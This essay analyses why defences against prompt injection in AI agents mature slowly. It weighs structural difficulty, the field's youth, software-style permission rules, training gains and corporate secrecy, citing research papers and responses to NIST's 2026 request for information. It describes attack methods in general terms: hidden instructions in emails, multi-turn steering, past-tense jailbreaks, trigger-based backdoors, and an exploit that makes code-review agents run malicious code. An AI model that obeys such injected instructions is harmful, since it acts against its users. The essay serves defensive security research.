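Rando and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic and two at the university ETH Zurich, make the most detailed case that the problem itself has become harder. They write about language models in general. Applied to agents, their argument is roughly this:

1. Defences improve when researchers can define an attack, search for its most damaging form and check each other's results.
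2. An injection has no natural limit like the pixel cap. Researchers could impose one, for example by allowing only a short block of text in a fixed place, but they have mostly chosen to study realistic attackers instead. A limit on length would also mean less than the pixel cap did, since even a short text can be hostile.
3. No program reliably finds the strongest injection. Attackers built on language models are improving fast and might solve this, but so far each improvement has also changed how strong the existing defences appear.
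4. Researchers therefore struggle to tell a strong defence from one that nobody has attacked well.
5. So agent defences will mature more slowly than classifier defences did, even with equal time and effort.

The paper lists seven difficulties and marks which ones affect each of six research areas. Two of the areas, membership inference and unlearning, concern training data. Membership inference means working out whether a given text was in a model's training set, and unlearning means making a trained model forget something.

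| Difficulty | Jailbreaks | Models that resist retraining by an attacker | Poisoning and backdoors | Prompt injection | Membership inference | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining success | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Limiting the attacks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Delimiting the data | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Searching for attacks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Building principled defences | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
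| Measuring harm and utility | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Reproducing results | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |

Prompt injection has six of the seven problems. The exception is delimiting data, which means deciding where one training example ends and the next begins.

Rando and colleagues begin their case study of prompt injection with the difficulty of building a test environment. A fair test needs an agent with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build, so many researchers simulate the tools and have a language model judge the results. The attacker can hide an instruction in harmless text or steer the agent gradually over several turns. The agent may call tools many times before it finishes, and a researcher who can't see the steps in between has little information for improving an attack. Companies also keep changing their models and filters, so a result from one month may not hold the next.

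Some of the case study is out of date. It says that most attacks are handwritten and that few models with public weights work well as agents. Search programs and trained attackers have since become common, and Kurakin and colleagues could test three capable models with public weights.

The six ticks also aren't equally important. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear, and AgentDojo can use a short program to check whether an email was sent. Success is hard to define mainly when the user has delegated a decision. If Mara asks her agent to do what Tom's email says, whether an action counts as an attack depends on what she would have wanted. Results are hard to reproduce largely because companies keep their systems closed, which they could change. Even if every company published everything, it would still be hard to limit attacks, search for them and build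 principled defences.

Schwinn and colleagues describe a further problem that makes bad tests harder to notice. In image research, an attacker who can change an image without limit should always win, since they can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. If a defence survived an unlimited attack, researchers therefore knew the test was faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without any limit, so a success rate of zero is no longer evidence of a faulty test.

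They recommend smaller problems with clear answers. For example, a researcher could train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, then measure how well a search program recovers the key. The researcher would know in advance that a successful attack exists, and nobody would need to judge whether a response was harmful. They also want separate tests for different harms, because a single score that mixes copyright violations with toxic language can make it hard to tell weak security from a developer's decision to allow something. Kurakin and colleagues' test for agents follows part of this advice, since it counted an attack as successful only if the agent made one exact tool call.

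Schwinn and colleagues concede that simple problems can mislead researchers. People discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past the safeguards of most leading models, and automated attacks had not found this. Models also change so quickly that a defence may be obsolete by the time researchers have studied it properly. With language, unlike with images, a detector can use the meaning of a request or response, and this has helped against jailbreaks.

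Rando and colleagues also respond to the view that research looks harder only because it has moved from toy problems to real security. They agree that demonstrating a real attack is useful when the harm is clear, but think scientific progress depends on narrower problems. Some researchers also argue that language models should be easier to defend than classifiers, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. An attacker can get round this by splitting a harmful request into harmless questions. The argument doesn't apply to most injections anyway, because the attacker's goal is an action that the user sometimes wants too, such as when Mara asks her agent to forward an email.

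### An agent is a software system

On this view, comparing agents with classifiers is a mistake from the start:

1. A classifier's answer is its whole product, so a defence has to make the answer right. The language model in an agent only proposes actions, and ordinary software carries them out.
2. Engineers can restrict that software with rules that hold whatever the model outputs. Such rules work badly when the right action depends on untrusted text, as when the notes name the person who should receive them. David C's answer is that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.
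3. Security engineers already have decades of experience with permissions, isolation and logs.
4. So agents should be judged as software, and by that standard their defences are less immature than they look.

David C describes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After Mara's agent reads a stranger's email, it may do only what the stranger could do, which doesn't include opening her bank's messages or sending mail from her account. The rule is easy to understand and check, but it would stop the agent from answering the stranger on Mara's behalf, which is one of the main reasons to have an email agent.

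Replies to CAISI's request for information, which closed in March 2026, show how widely people hold this view. The Technology Policy Institute counted more than 80 substantive comments. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to agents instead of creating new ones. Respondents most often recommended minimal permissions, isolation and checks while the agent runs. Several, including the Frontier Model Forum and the security company CrowdStrike, wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model.

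The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, considers the most pressing threat to be people sharing their passwords and access keys with agents, not a new technical exploit. Once an agent logs in as a user, the records can't show which of them sent a message, and this would be a problem even if models never obeyed injected instructions.

However, respondents also said that existing practice isn't enough. In NIST's summary, AI 800-5, Riggs and colleagues report that respondents widely agreed security concerns were a barrier to adopting agents, and that they asked the government for practical guidance, standards and help with sharing information. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that access control and monitoring are old concerns, but that traditional software follows predefined instructions while an agent chooses its own actions. Organisations therefore have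 to trust the agent's judgement as well as its code, and CNAS says the field lacks mature frameworks for this.

Monitoring was one of the weakest areas. The Technology Policy Institute reported that respondents thought it essential but considered standards for logging agents' actions underdeveloped. For research, Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, and Lockheed Martin wanted a shared database of AI vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum asked for repeatable ways to measure resistance to injection and for test attacks on realistic production systems. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, far above what they think agents offer.

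Some respondents recommended what they sell. For example, identity companies asked for identity checks, and monitoring companies asked for monitoring. Respondents' agreement that defences inside the model are insufficient may also rest on a few studies. Two respondents cited adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time, apparently the result reported by Nasr and colleagues.

Responding to attacks may require the most adaptation. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Participants warned that ordinary monitoring can miss prompt injection and that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent with access to many services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same system can behave differently the next time. MeriTalk's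 *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to revise its main guide to incident response.

### Training is already closing the gap

People who are optimistic about training can point to measured improvements:

1. On the same tests, newer models are harder to hijack than older ones. OpenAI and Google have both reported large falls in attack success rates.
2. Developers can now generate attacks automatically, so better models also produce better training attacks. Criminals will get better models too, but developers have them first and can train against them before release.
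3. A company that uses a commercial model gets the improvement with the next update, without redesigning its agent.
4. So training will provide most of the protection that agents now lack.

Rando and colleagues argue that resistance to the strongest attacks has barely improved, though they accept that newer models may well be harder to attack on average. The title of an earlier version of their paper from 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, fits this argument better than the current subtitle, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

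The average attack success rate still matters a great deal against mass attacks. If a criminal sends the same injection to a million agents, cutting its success rate from 5% to 0.5% prevents 45,000 hijackings and leaves 5,000. The average matters much less when an attacker wants only one particular person's bank messages and can test attacks on the same model beforehand. In that case, it matters more whether any successful wording exists.

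Recent agents remain vulnerable. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, reports an attack on agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. When a user asks one to check someone else's code for security problems, instructions hidden in the material can make the agent run malicious code on the user's computer. One exploit doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but this one affects people using an agent to protect themselves.

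Developers don't seem to rely on training alone. In its response to CAISI, Anthropic describes tool permissions that users can set and steps where users review and approve the agent's plan. Training can improve protection without making it easier to verify, since customers still have to trust the developer's own tests.

### Closed models and unreleased attacks

Secrecy is another cause of the gap, and none of the five explanations fully covers it. When a commercial model starts resisting an attack, outsiders often can't tell why. Schwinn and colleagues give an example from 2023, when researchers tuned attack strings on public models and found that they also worked on the largest commercial ones. Some of those commercial models soon resisted the strings, but it remains unclear whether the developers had made them more robust or had only blocked that kind of attack.

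A classifier defence became credible only after someone other than its inventor had tried to break it. Schwinn and colleagues say that adaptive attacks have beaten more than 50 published classifier defences. They doubted that this would happen again with language models, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks are inefficient. Zhan and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues broke 20 defences between them in the same year, so that doubt was too pessimistic. But the group that broke 12 of the 20 included staff of three large AI developers, so universities may still lack the resources for such attacks.

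Schwinn and colleagues want companies to offer outside researchers fixed versions of their models for guaranteed periods. They also want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code. Asking researchers to publish attack code is harder for agents than it was for image classifiers, because a public program that reliably hijacks email agents could do immediate damage.

Companies have both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't easily separate the two. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that layered and partly secret safeguards have protected users. But secrecy prevents the rigorous tests that would show how much protection remains once attackers learn how the safeguards work.

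### Which explanations can be true together

Several of the explanations are compatible. David C thinks the model may never be safe from injection, and therefore wants engineers to secure the software around it. Training the model to resist injections is compatible with this approach, since a model that obeys fewer injections leaves fewer for the other safeguards to stop. The view that classifiers are also unsafe conflicts with the structural explanation only if "the gap" means a gap in knowledge. Both fields can offer poor protection even if researchers in one measure that protection much better.

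The two explanations that conflict most are the field's youth and structural difficulty. Both explain why agent research has no accepted attack today, but if youth is the reason, one should emerge with time, while structural difficulty gives reasons to doubt that. On present evidence, the structural explanation is stronger for certificates and for the search for attacks, where the obstacles come from text itself. Secrecy explains more of the difficulty in reproducing results. Youth probably accounts for some of the missing guidance and shared tools, which people can produce once they know what they need.

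Researchers could test whether the gap exists because the field is young or because the problem is structurally harder by attacking the same defended agent every year with the newest attacking models. SecPO's public models already make this possible. If the success rate levels off and different laboratories get about the same figure, the field is approaching a standard evaluation like AutoAttack. If the rate jumps with every new attacking model, more time alone isn't solving the problem.

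Researchers could test whether the field has made its work harder than necessary by agreeing on an artificial limit for attacks, such as 50 words in one email, aimed at one public model and one forbidden action. If results soon became comparable and defences improved steadily, that would suggest the field could have set such a limit earlier. If progress stalled even then, it would support the warning from Rando and colleagues that a field unable to solve narrow problems has little hope of solving broad ones.

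A company could test how much secrecy matters by giving several outside teams the same fixed version of its agent, with filters they can switch on and off. If the teams got similar results, that would suggest that lack of access had been the main obstacle. If skilled teams with full access still got very different results, the difficulty would be in finding the attacks.

The case for treating agents as software depends on what people ask agents to do. If real requests rarely require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, as in AgentDojo's workspace tasks, fixed rules outside the model could protect most of its work. If they often do, as in the banking and Slack tasks, much of its work will still depend on the model's judgement of untrusted text, and the comparison with classifiers is fair.
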